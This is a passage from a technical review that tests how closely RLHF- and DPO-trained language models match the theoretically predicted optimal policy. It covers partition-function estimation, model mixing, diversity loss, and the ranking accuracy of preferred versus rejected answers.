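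Huang and colleagues did better with the hybrid, reaching a length-controlled win rate of 52.2% with a 9-billion-parameter policy and their own training schedule, against 48.8% for Bradley-Terry with a standard schedule. Their schedule gives the cyclic term no weight in the first round and 42% of its full weight by the third, while the score gets more than its full weight throughout. In a separate comparison of schedules, reversing the order so that the cyclic term dominated early lowered the win rate from 41.9% to 38.7%, so even a system designed around cycles trained better when the single score came first.

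Developers can also change the data to suit the model. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* searches for circular labels among similar prompts and answers, corrects or down-weights those that contradict a trusted reward model, and then fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. This may well remove mistakes, but it would also remove the three annotators' majority cycle, even though none of them made a mistake. A transitivity test on the cleaned data would therefore partly measure the effect of the cleaning.

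## The predicted optimal distribution

RLHF trains on a single score even when no score fits the labels. The formula for the predicted optimum takes that score as given, so a researcher can test the formula with a flawed reward model or a hand-written rule. The test checks whether the trained policy matches the optimum for that reward. A policy could fail to match it because the optimiser stopped early or got stuck, or because the network cannot represent the optimum.

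### Distance from the optimum

Write $J(\pi)$ for the RLHF objective at one prompt, which the derivation rewrote as $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. At the optimum the last term is zero, so $J(\pi^*) = \beta\log Z$. Subtracting gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The shortfall in the objective is therefore $\beta$ times the policy's distance from the predicted optimum, which *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves as a lemma. In the three-answer example with $\beta = 1$, the reference model is 0.33 nats from the optimum, and a policy that always gives answer C is 0.64 nats away. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.) A distance of 0.64 nats means that the answers a policy gives are, on a geometric average, about 1.9 times as likely under that policy as under the optimum.

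Two policies trained with the same reward, reference model and $\beta$ can be ranked without knowing $Z$, because $Z$ cancels when one policy's shortfall is subtracted from the other's. For this reason, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends reward minus KL penalty as a metric. But the better of the two policies may still be far from the optimum.

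Another check compares the training reward with the implicit reward on individual answers. At the optimum, the training reward equals the implicit reward plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for every answer to a prompt. If the difference between the two rewards varies across answers to the same prompt, the trained policy is not the optimum. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the answers used in this test can come from any model. This is useful because a sample from the trained policy would miss any answers that the policy has stopped producing.

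A developer who has just finished an RLHF run already has the reward model, the two language models and $\beta$, which are all this test needs. But few studies have tested the formula directly on language models. Recent work mostly uses the condition to design new training losses.

### Estimating Z from samples

To find out how far a policy is from the optimum, and not just which of two policies is closer, one needs $\log Z$. The sum over all possible answers is also an average over the reference model, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) writes it:

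$$Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

This suggests sampling some answers from the reference model, computing $e^{r/\beta}$ for each and taking the mean. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with eight answers per prompt, on maths problems where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

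The estimate becomes unreliable when $\beta$ is small. If the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight sampled answers are wrong.

| β | Weight of a correct answer, exp(1/β) | True β log Z | Estimate with no correct answer | Estimate with one correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.001 | about 10^434 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.998 |

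At the smaller $\beta$, the estimate is either almost exactly right or wrong by nearly the whole range of the reward. An error of 0.998 in $\beta\log Z$ is an error of 998 nats in $\log Z$. Estimation can be even harder with graded rewards, because a few very rare, high-scoring answers may account for most of the average.

Brantley and colleagues therefore estimate $\beta\log Z$ with $\beta = 0.5$, but train with $\beta = 0.001$. Their method, A*-PO, uses least squares to fit $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to the reward minus this estimate. If both stages used the same $\beta$ and the estimate were exact, the predicted optimum would fit perfectly, and any remaining error would indicate a departure from the formula. With these two values of $\beta$, no policy can fit perfectly. In the 10% example, a perfect fit would require each correct answer to become about $e^{750}$ times more likely,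 but the total probability of correct answers can increase at most tenfold.

A*-PO still works well as a training method. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with it scored 76.2% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 74.4% for PPO and 73.2% for GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. Training with A*-PO also took about half as long. These results are not evidence that the policy matches the predicted optimum.

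Rewarding correct answers with 1 and wrong answers with 0 allows a much simpler test. If the reference model is correct with probability $p$, then $Z = 1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}$, and the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.3$ that factor is about 28, so a success rate of 10% should rise to 76%, and a rate of 1% should rise to 22%. A researcher could check this by counting correct answers to each prompt before and after training.

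### Bounding log Z from both sides

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed a way to check whether an estimate of $\log Z$ is accurate. The average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over a finite sample equals $Z$ on average, but its logarithm is too low on average because the logarithm curves downwards, so it provides a lower bound on $\log Z$. If one of the sampled answers comes from the predicted optimum, the logarithm is too high on average, which provides an upper bound. When the two bounds are close, $\log Z$ is known to within a small error.

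Plain sampling may need an impractical number of answers to bring the bounds together. *Sequential Monte Carlo* uses the samples better by writing many answers in parallel and, after each token, copying the promising partial answers and dropping the poor ones. The reward arrives only when an answer is complete, so Zhao and colleagues train a *twist function* to estimate, from a partial answer, the average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ if the reference model were to finish it. The final weights use the true reward, so a bad twist function makes the bounds looser but not wrong.

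The experiment used TinyStories, a language model with 33 million parameters, to look for stories that a classifier judged more than 99% likely to be toxic. Plain sampling from the model generally found none. Resampling with the twist function eventually produced tight bounds, and also using the function to choose tokens required far fewer samples.

Computing the upper bound requires an exact sample from the optimal distribution, which is usually unavailable. Zhao and colleagues could get one by drawing answers from the reference model and accepting each with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. For the rare toxic stories, this could take hundreds of thousands of draws.

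With $\log Z$ in hand, they measured how far fine-tuned models were from their predicted optima on three tasks:

- toxic stories from TinyStories, with the classifier's probability of toxicity in place of $e^{r/\beta}$;
- one-star product reviews from GPT-2 Medium, beginning "I bought this";
- infilling, where TinyStories had to write 15 tokens leading into a given 10-token continuation.

They compared PPO with distributional policy gradient (DPG). PPO minimises the divergence from the policy to the optimum, while DPG minimises the divergence from the optimum to the policy. The second divergence is large when the policy rarely gives answers that are common under the optimum. The table shows both divergences in nats.

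| Task | PPO: policy to optimum | PPO: optimum to policy | DPG: policy to optimum | DPG: optimum to policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| One-star reviews | 1.04 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Infilling | 19.37 | 14.07 | 13.27 | 4.90 |

PPO missed the optimum on every task, even though the models were small and the rewards were known exactly. The gap was moderate on the stories and reviews, at about 1 nat, but exceeded 1 nat per token on infilling.

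The infilling result also helps to explain why PPO fell short of the optimum. DPG came 6 nats closer than PPO on the measure that PPO minimises. If the two networks had equal capacity, PPO's network could have represented a better policy than the one it learned, so at least 6 nats of its gap came from training. But DPG had an unusual advantage on this task because it could learn from exact samples of the optimum. The reviews show the same pattern less clearly, since the uncertainty on PPO's 1.04 is 0.31.

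None of these rewards came from human preferences, and the models are tiny by current standards. No comparable measurement seems to exist for a large model after ordinary RLHF.

### Mixing models in place of retraining

The formula also predicts how models trained with different values of $\beta$ are related. Dividing $\beta$ by a number $\lambda$ raises the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ to the power $\lambda$. That factor is proportional to the ratio of the optimum to the reference model, so

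$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\lambda}\;\pi^*_{\beta}(y\mid x)^{\lambda}.$$

In the three-answer example, $\lambda = 2$ turns the optimum for $\beta = 1$ into the one for $\beta = 0.5$, which has probabilities of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. This calculation doesn't require the reward.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this relation to try out different penalty strengths without retraining. The method also tests the theory, because if training reaches the predicted optimum, a mixture of the reference and tuned models should behave like a model retrained at strength $\beta/\lambda$.

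In practice, the two models are mixed one token at a time, by taking a weighted average of the raw scores they give each possible next token. This only approximates the formula. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Two begin with "Dear" and have reference probabilities of 25% each, and the third begins with "Hi" and has 50%. With $\beta = 1$ and rewards of 2.20, 0 and 1.61, the optimum starts with "Dear" half the time, just as the reference model does. Halving $\beta$ should raise this to 62%, because one of the "Dear" answers has the highest reward. Token-by-token mixing leaves it at 50%, because the two models agree about the first word and the mixing uses only their scores for the next token.

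Liu and colleagues first trained a small summarisation model with PPO, giving a reward of 0 to summaries of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 to all others. The mixed models earned similar rewards to the retrained models across the values of $\lambda$, and their summaries had similar length distributions.

They then turned to summarising Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on human preferences. Starting from a policy trained at $\beta = 0.1$, they set $\lambda$ to values from 0.5 to 10 and asked the language model PaLM 2 to judge summaries of 1,000 posts. The win rates of mixed and retrained models generally agreed well, even at $\lambda = 10$. The mixtures suggested that a weaker penalty would produce better summaries, and retraining confirmed this.

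The mixed and retrained models agreed less well on a measure based on their probabilities. Liu and colleagues counted how often each model gave the human-preferred summary in a pair a higher average log-probability per token than the other summary. The mixed and retrained models had similar results at small $\lambda$ but differed more as $\lambda$ grew. Models with similar win rates can therefore have different distributions.

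Some text also broke down at high $\lambda$. When Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained with DPO, refused to explain credit card fraud, its words began to run together at $\lambda = 10$. A version of PaLM 2, asked to rewrite a list of arguments as prose, copied the arguments word for word and added stray characters at $\lambda = 5$. These failures do not necessarily contradict the formula, because the true optimum under a very weak penalty might also sacrifice fluency for reward. Checking whether the mixing was at fault would require comparing the output with that of a model retrained at the same strength, and neither example includes this comparison.

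In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on image generators. They compared 15 pairs of mixed and retrained models with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. PickScore, a learned measure of image preference, differed by 0.00036 on average, about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation of 0.0014, so the agreement is good but not exact. Quality declined when $\lambda$ was well above 1. Agreement is easier to achieve when $\lambda$ is below 1, because the mixture then lies between two existing models.

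Mixed and retrained models could agree perfectly and still not match the formula. If log-ratios rose with reward at half the predicted slope for every value of $\beta$, mixing would reproduce retraining exactly, but no model would match the formula. The length experiment offered a way to check this. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies the odds of an acceptable length by about 22,000, so a reference model that hit the range 1% of the time should hit it 99.6% of the time after training. Liu and colleagues compared mixed models with retrained ones, not with this prediction.

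### Does the optimum prescribe a loss of diversity?

Researchers often find that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers better but less varied. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this loss of variety is a property of the predicted optimum rather than a failure to reach it. They start from the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. At the optimum, this ratio equals the reference model's ratio multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward.

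With a small $\beta$, even a slight difference in reward produces an extreme preference in the optimal policy. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta = 0.001$ the optimal policy makes the better answer about $10^{43}$ times more likely than the other. A policy that regularly gave both answers would be far from optimal.

GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a small simulation with two groups of good answers. One group had a reward of 0.75 and the other a reward of 1, but the reference model made the better answers less likely. The formula predicts that the policy will switch to favouring the better group when $\beta$ falls below 0.132. The switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10, which directly confirms the prediction, though in a setting where each answer has its own adjustable probability.

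When answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so the answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves the same result for policy-gradient training with a KL penalty, provided training converges. A correct answer that was 15 times rarer than another stays 15 times rarer. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a lack of diversity, since they want every good answer to be likely.

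Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula. With right-or-wrong rewards and small $\beta$, the optimum removes the wrong answers and keeps all the correct ones in their original proportions. They attribute the loss of diversity to training, which minimises the divergence from the policy to the optimum and so penalises the policy little for missing some of the correct answers.

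They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Their method let them use either direction of divergence, or a compromise between the two, while keeping the target distribution fixed. Settings close to the usual direction succeeded most often on a single attempt, while settings near the opposite direction solved the most problems at least once in 256 attempts. If training had reached the target every time, the choice of direction would have made no difference, so the difference is good evidence that training affects diversity.

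The disagreement is partly about what needs explaining. When rewards are graded and the penalty is weak, the optimal distribution is itself narrow. When rewards are only right or wrong, the optimal distribution can explain why rare correct answers stay rare, but not why they become rarer.

The second kind of loss is easy to understand because the incentive to avoid it is so small. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, equally likely under the reference model, and a policy drops one of them. The policy's KL divergence from the optimum is then $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. At $\beta = 0.001$ this lowers the objective by only 0.0007, about as much as one extra mistake in 1,400 answers. Sampling noise during training can easily hide a penalty this small. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a study of image generators, adds that the KL penalty acts only on samples that the current policy produces.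 Once the policy has almost stopped producing an answer, there is therefore little to bring it back.

Some developers set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the penalty. Every mixture of correct answers then earns the same reward, so the objective does not favour a narrow one. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) nevertheless finds that diversity keeps falling during training without the penalty, so the training process itself must cause the decline. Adding the penalty preserved some diversity but lowered accuracy on the training problems.

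*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) varied the penalty from 0.001 to 0.3 on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. On the PantryPlan task, the strongest penalty gave a diversity score of 0.93, close to the initial model's 0.91, as the formula suggests. On MathIR, a maths task, the same penalty gave a score of only 0.10, and the model solved 21% of problems within eight attempts. The low diversity would be evidence against the formula only if the initial model had been much more varied on that task.

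The algorithm may also be aiming at a different optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and GRPO maximise stand-ins that only approximate the objective behind the formula. GX-Chen and colleagues add that some versions of GRPO may have penalised the KL divergence in the reverse of the intended direction, from the reference model to the policy. This changes the solution to

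$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\Lambda - r(x,y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number larger than any reward, chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. In the three-answer example, the probabilities would be 0.21, 0.22 and 0.57 instead of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. A mismatch with the usual formula could therefore come from the code that computes the penalty.

GX-Chen and colleagues also deliberately changed the optimum. They adjusted the rewards of all answers above a quality threshold, giving rarer ones a larger bonus, so that the formula assigned every good answer the same probability. Language models trained on these rewards gave more varied answers without losing quality. The models moved in the direction the formula predicts, but almost any theory of training would predict that a bonus for rare answers makes them more common.

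In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found a loss that the formula does not prescribe. They trained models on two-option questions about cultural values, always favouring one side, such as individualism over collectivism. For RLHF, they removed sampling noise by computing the reward and the KL penalty exactly over the two options. As training continued, the models increasingly chose the favoured side on neutral questions.

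The formula predicts that even a slight majority can cause this narrowing. If 55% of labels favour one side, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is 0.20. If the reference model is evenly split, the optimal policy should then choose that side 88% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, and almost always at $\beta = 0.01$.

But the models also became worse at arguing for the other side when a prompt told them to, and a weaker penalty increased this decline under both RLHF and DPO. The formula treats each prompt separately and the training data contained no such instructions, so the objective did not favour changing the answers to those prompts. They probably changed because the network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on neutral questions affected its answers to these prompts too.

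## The ranking of preferred and rejected answers

Measuring a policy's distance from its predicted optimum requires a reward and an estimate of the partition function. Many researchers do something simpler and check whether the tuned model gives the preferred answer in a labelled pair a higher probability than the rejected one. As the derivation showed, even a perfectly trained policy can fail this check on some pairs.

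For any model $\pi$, write

$$\delta_\pi = \log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

and call this the preferred answer's *lead*. A negative lead means that the rejected answer is more likely. *Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs with a positive lead under the trained policy. The gap in implicit reward within a pair is $\beta(\delta_\pi - \delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so the *reward accuracy* of a DPO policy is the share of pairs whose lead is larger under the policy than under the reference model.

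A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The three-answer example at $\beta = 4$ had perfect reward accuracy and zero ranking accuracy. Conversely, if training lowers every lead from 5 to 2, ranking accuracy is 100% and reward accuracy is zero. Training has shifted the policy towards the rejected answers, and its rankings are still correct only because the reference model's leads were large enough. Under RLHF the two measures usually describe different networks, since reward accuracy is measured on the reward model and ranking accuracy on the policy.

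Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* that, after DPO training, ranking answers by implicit reward and ranking them by probability give the same order for only about half of pairs, which is how often two unrelated rankings would agree.

### Scores of released models

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) opened the question in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They chose ranking accuracy because people sample answers from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model, though they do not recommend this accuracy as a measure of quality. They tested more than a dozen open models on six preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, where four people judged each pair, four released chat models of about 7 billion parameters ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, worse than guessing.

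Much of this comes from length, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability. If each token lowers the log-probability by 1 nat on average, a 100-token answer is $e^{50}$ times as likely as a 150-token answer of the same quality. People tend to prefer the longer answer, so the preferred answer tends to have the lower probability. On the Stanford Human Preferences test set, where the labels come from Reddit votes, raw ranking accuracy was 23% to 25% for every model, meaning that each model gave the rejected answer the higher probability in about three-quarters of pairs.

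Chen and colleagues therefore also report a length-normalised version, which compares the average log-probability per token. On this measure, the four chat models score 53% to 54% on AlpacaFarm. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how to sample answers from the normalised probabilities. The normalised score therefore describes a distribution that the model does not use to generate answers.

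Preference training barely changed either score. Zephyr's length-normalised accuracy was 54.5% before DPO and 54.3% after, and its raw accuracy went from 41.5% to 42.1%. Tülu 2's length-normalised accuracy went from 53.2% to 53.4%, and its raw accuracy from 41.9% to 42.1%. The dataset made a much larger difference. On a synthetic dataset, Zephyr's length-normalised accuracy was 94.3% before DPO and 95.1% after, and the much older GPT-2 scored 81.5% without preference training.

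### The accuracy that perfect training would give

A low score counts against the theory only if the predicted optimum would score higher. To find out, Chen and colleagues took the formula for the optimum and replaced the reward gap with the log-odds of the raters' votes, as the Bradley-Terry model allows. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer $y_w$, then

$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

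The *idealised ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the right-hand side is positive. It depends on the reference model, on how strongly raters agree, and on $\beta$.

If the reference model gives the rejected answer $e^5$ (about 148) times the probability of the preferred answer, and 80% of raters choose the preferred answer, then the reference lead is −5 and the log-odds of the raters' preference are $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

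| β | Shift from the labels | Lead at the optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.86 | 8.86 | The preferred answer is about 7,000 times as likely as the rejected one. |
| 0.5 | 2.77 | −2.23 | The rejected answer is still about 9 times as likely as the preferred one. |

The ranking changes at $\beta = 0.28$. Both optimal policies have an implicit reward gap of 1.39, so both get the pair right on reward accuracy. At 1 nat per token, a shift of 13.86 is enough to rank the preferred answer higher if it is 13 tokens longer than the rejected one, but not if it is 14 tokens longer. Even with $\beta = 0.1$ and a clear majority, a perfectly trained policy will rank many longer preferred answers below shorter rejected ones.

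Chen and colleagues computed the idealised accuracy on AlpacaFarm. They did not know every developer's $\beta$, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10 and compared the measured accuracy with the median idealised accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Normalised, measured | Normalised, idealised | Raw, measured | Raw, idealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54 | 98 | 42 | 99 |
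| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 53 | 97 | 42 | 99 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53 | 97 | 40 | 99 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54 | 73 | 40 | 93 |

The difference between the idealised and measured scores, called the *alignment gap*, ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points. The measured scores are reliable, but the idealised ones are probably too high.

One cause is how the researchers handled unanimous votes. When all four raters agree, the log-odds are infinite, so the researchers added 0.001 to the losing share, which brings the log-odds down to 6.9. If the true share is 80%, all four raters will choose the preferred answer 41% of the time, and each time the formula will use 6.9 instead of the correct 1.39. Adding half a vote to each side, a common remedy, would give 2.2.

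The raw ceilings are also hard to reconcile with the formula. For Zephyr, the lowest of the five is 90%, which must belong to $\beta = 10$. At that strength, even a unanimous vote shifts the lead by only 0.69 nats. Zephyr's reference model ranks 41.5% of pairs correctly, so to reach 90%, nearly half of all pairs would have to be wrong by less than 0.69 nats. Leads between whole answers are usually much larger. Yang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 46.69 for these leads on another dataset.

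To compute the length-normalised ceilings, the researchers put the normalised reference probabilities into the same formula, which holds only for whole answers. If two answers are each 100 tokens long, normalising cannot change which of them is more likely. Yet the modified formula divides the reference model's lead for one answer over the other by 100 and leaves the shift from the labels unchanged, so the labels count for 100 times too much.

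Finally, the formula describes a policy trained on the same pairs it is tested on. The developers of these models mostly used other data, so some of the gap may reflect poor generalisation to new pairs.

### Pairs that training leaves in the wrong order

Chen and colleagues avoided the last problem by training their own models and testing them on the pairs used in training. They ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, three times each, with Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. The loss fell steadily and the implicit reward gaps grew. But when Pythia's validation loss reached its lowest point, where a developer would normally stop, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model misranked. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

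A pair is ranked correctly exactly when its DPO loss is at most $-\log\sigma(-\beta\,\delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where the reference lead $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's log-probability for the preferred answer minus its log-probability for the rejected one. Every pair starts training with a loss of 0.69. If the reference lead is −5, the loss has to fall to 0.47 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and to 0.08 when $\beta$ is 0.5. If the lead is −50 and $\beta$ is 0.1, it has to fall to 0.007. The hardest pairs in the dataset were much longer than the easy ones, as expected if the size of the lead grows with length.

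Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that the DPO objective is poorly suited to correcting rankings, but so is the RLHF objective it came from. When 80% of raters prefer an answer, the optimal policy has a loss of $-\log 0.8 = 0.22$ on a label that agrees with them. As the formula predicts, the optimum corrects the pair at $\beta = 0.1$, where the threshold is 0.47, and leaves it misranked at $\beta = 0.5$, where the threshold is 0.08. The optimum may therefore leave some of the experiment's uncorrected pairs misranked, while others are pairs that training had not reached. The dialogue dataset has one label per pair, so it provides no vote shares to separate the two groups.

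Yuan and colleagues call the same behaviour *premature satisfaction*. In their example, $\beta$ is 1 and training has raised a lead from −3 to −1. The ranking is still wrong, but the weight that DPO puts on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. Whether this is premature depends on the labels. The implicit reward gap is now 2, which corresponds to an 88% preference for the preferred answer. If 88% of labels do favour that answer, each of them raises the lead with a weight of 0.12, each of the other 12% lowers it with a weight of 0.88, and the updates cancel on average. The policy has then learned the preference rate in the labels. If 99% of labels favour the preferred answer, further training would still raise the lead.

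### The reference-model condition

Misranked pairs are also the basis for the objection by Yang and colleagues that DPO is not always equivalent to RLHF. They require the optimal policy to rank every pair correctly, which amounts to a condition on the reference model:

$$\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} > -\frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

for all pairs in the data. Where it fails, they argue, DPO pursues only an advantage relative to the reference model.

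In their appendix, they concede part of the argument by accepting that the substitution behind the DPO loss is valid whatever the sign of the optimal lead. They attribute the difference to the lead at which each objective is optimised. The DPO loss on a pair always falls as the lead grows, so its minimum is at an infinite lead, whereas the RLHF optimum has a finite lead that may be negative.

This is correct if every label favours the same answer. But under the Bradley-Terry model, which Yang and colleagues assume, some labels favour the other one. Let $p$ be the share that favour $y_w$, and write $z = \beta(\delta_\pi - \delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The average loss on the pair and its derivative are

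$$L(z) = -p\log\sigma(z) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-z), \qquad L'(z) = \sigma(z) - p.$$

The average loss is lowest where $\sigma(z) = p$, so $z$ equals the true reward gap, as it does at the RLHF optimum. The calculation does not depend on the sign of the lead. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the average loss is 0.500 at the optimal lead of −2.23 and 0.579 at a lead of zero, so a DPO policy that ranked this pair correctly would fit the labels worse.

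The formal proof has the same weakness. To show that the objectives differ when the condition fails, it raises a lead slightly above the RLHF optimum and shows that the DPO loss falls. This calculation counts only labels that favour the preferred answer, and its result does not depend on the reference lead, so the same argument would show that the objectives differ even when the condition holds. The half of the proof that argues for equivalence uses Bradley-Terry probabilities instead.

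With only one label per pair, training can push the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one towards infinity. This risk applies to all pairs alike, whether or not the reference model ranks them correctly. It comes from having too few labels, a problem Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already identified.

Yang and colleagues also define an *undesirable solution space*, the set of policies whose lead on a pair has grown but is still negative. When the condition fails with a strict inequality, the RLHF optimum lies inside this space. They acknowledge this in another appendix and call it the correct trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. They complain that, in practice, a falling DPO loss does not reveal misranked pairs. This is a fair warning, though a developer can find these pairs by computing the leads, and can correct more of them by lowering $\beta$, as in RLHF.

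### What the 45.5% measures

Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of the UltraFeedback dataset, with $\beta = 0.1$, and found that the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs. The reward gap divided by $\beta$ averaged 0.20, while the reference leads had a standard deviation of 46.69.

Because these numbers are so far apart, the reward can hardly affect the result. The researchers later confirmed this on deliberately worsened models, where the reference lead was negative for 53.2%, 56.9% and 60.1% of pairs and the condition failed for nearly the same shares, 52.9%, 56.8% and 60.0%. The violation rate is in effect the share of pairs that the reference model misranks. Yuan and colleagues counted that share directly on UltraFeedback and found about 45%, even for a reference model already trained on preferences with SimPO.

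The average of 0.20 is suspiciously small. With $\beta = 0.1$, it implies an average reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers would then choose the preferred answer only 50.5% of the time, so their labels would be almost pure noise.

The scale of the reward may be the cause. The dataset is named after ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). ArmoRM's scores are not log-odds. During training, Wang and colleagues multiplied them by a learned factor, which started at 100, before putting them into the Bradley-Terry loss. If the 0.20 comes from raw ArmoRM scores and the factor stayed near 100, the typical reward gap is 2 rather than 0.02, which corresponds to an 88% preference.

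A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the reference leads follow a normal distribution with the reported spread, that every pair has the same reward gap, and that the average lead is about 5, which reproduces the 45.5%. The condition then fails for the following shares of pairs:

| β | Reward gap of 0.02 | Reward gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44% | almost none |
| 0.1 | 45.5% | 30% |
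| 0.5 | 46% | 42% |

Real leads and reward gaps vary less regularly, so only the pattern is reliable. With the larger gap, the violation rate depends heavily on $\beta$, and a developer who trains with a weak penalty may rarely encounter the problem. The 45.5% figure is therefore not a general property of DPO, or even of this model and dataset.

### Changing the objective to fix the ranking

A developer who does want correct rankings can ask for them. Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds the average lead, weighted by a number $\gamma$, to the RLHF objective. After an approximation, the loss for a pair becomes

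$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\delta_\pi-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}) - m\big), \qquad m = \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The margin $m$ raises the optimal lead by $m/\beta$. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, any margin above 1.11 corrects the ranking. But the implicit reward is then inaccurate, because its gap exceeds 2.5, which would correspond to a preference of more than 92% when the real one is 80%.

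The margin formula, taken literally, cannot work on answers of normal length. An answer with a log-probability of −100 has an inverse probability of about $10^{43}$, and the experiments used $\gamma = 0.25$. A working implementation presumably replaces the probability of the whole answer with something like a per-token average. If so, the theoretical guarantees do not carry over directly.

The method did somewhat better than DPO in ordinary training. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, its win rate was 32.6%, against 28.9% for DPO, and the 90% confidence intervals do not overlap.

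Yang and colleagues tested the role of the reference model by deliberately making it worse. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO and CPO on the remaining pairs, starting from the damaged model. The win rates below are length-controlled.

| Data used to damage the model | Condition fails | DPO win rate | CPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
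| 20% | 52.9% | 17.23% | 27.60% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.48% | 27.35% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 15.98% | 24.34% |

The researchers report that DPO gets worse as the damage increases, but its lowest score is in the middle row. They describe CPO as robust, but its score fell by more than 6 points at the mildest level of damage, from 33.97% with the undamaged model and the same AI judge. CPO's advantage over DPO is large and consistent, but its cause is less clear, because the damaged model was both the reference and the starting point, and the number of training pairs shrank as the damage grew. CPO pushes harder away from the reference model, which would help after a bad start whether or not the condition explains DPO's poor results. Starting from the undamaged model and using the damaged one only as the reference would separate the effect of a bad reference from that of a bad start.

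Yuan and colleagues' simpler method, HyPO, treats every negative reference lead as zero, so the optimal policy ranks all pairs as the majority of labellers do. In a comparison with otherwise identical training, ranking accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 55.9% with DPO to 60.4%, and an AI judge preferred HyPO's answers 55.9% of the time. The trained policy still misranks about 40% of pairs, even though the new objective no longer favours leaving any misranked. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from incomplete training, noisy labels or poor generalisation, not from the reference term.

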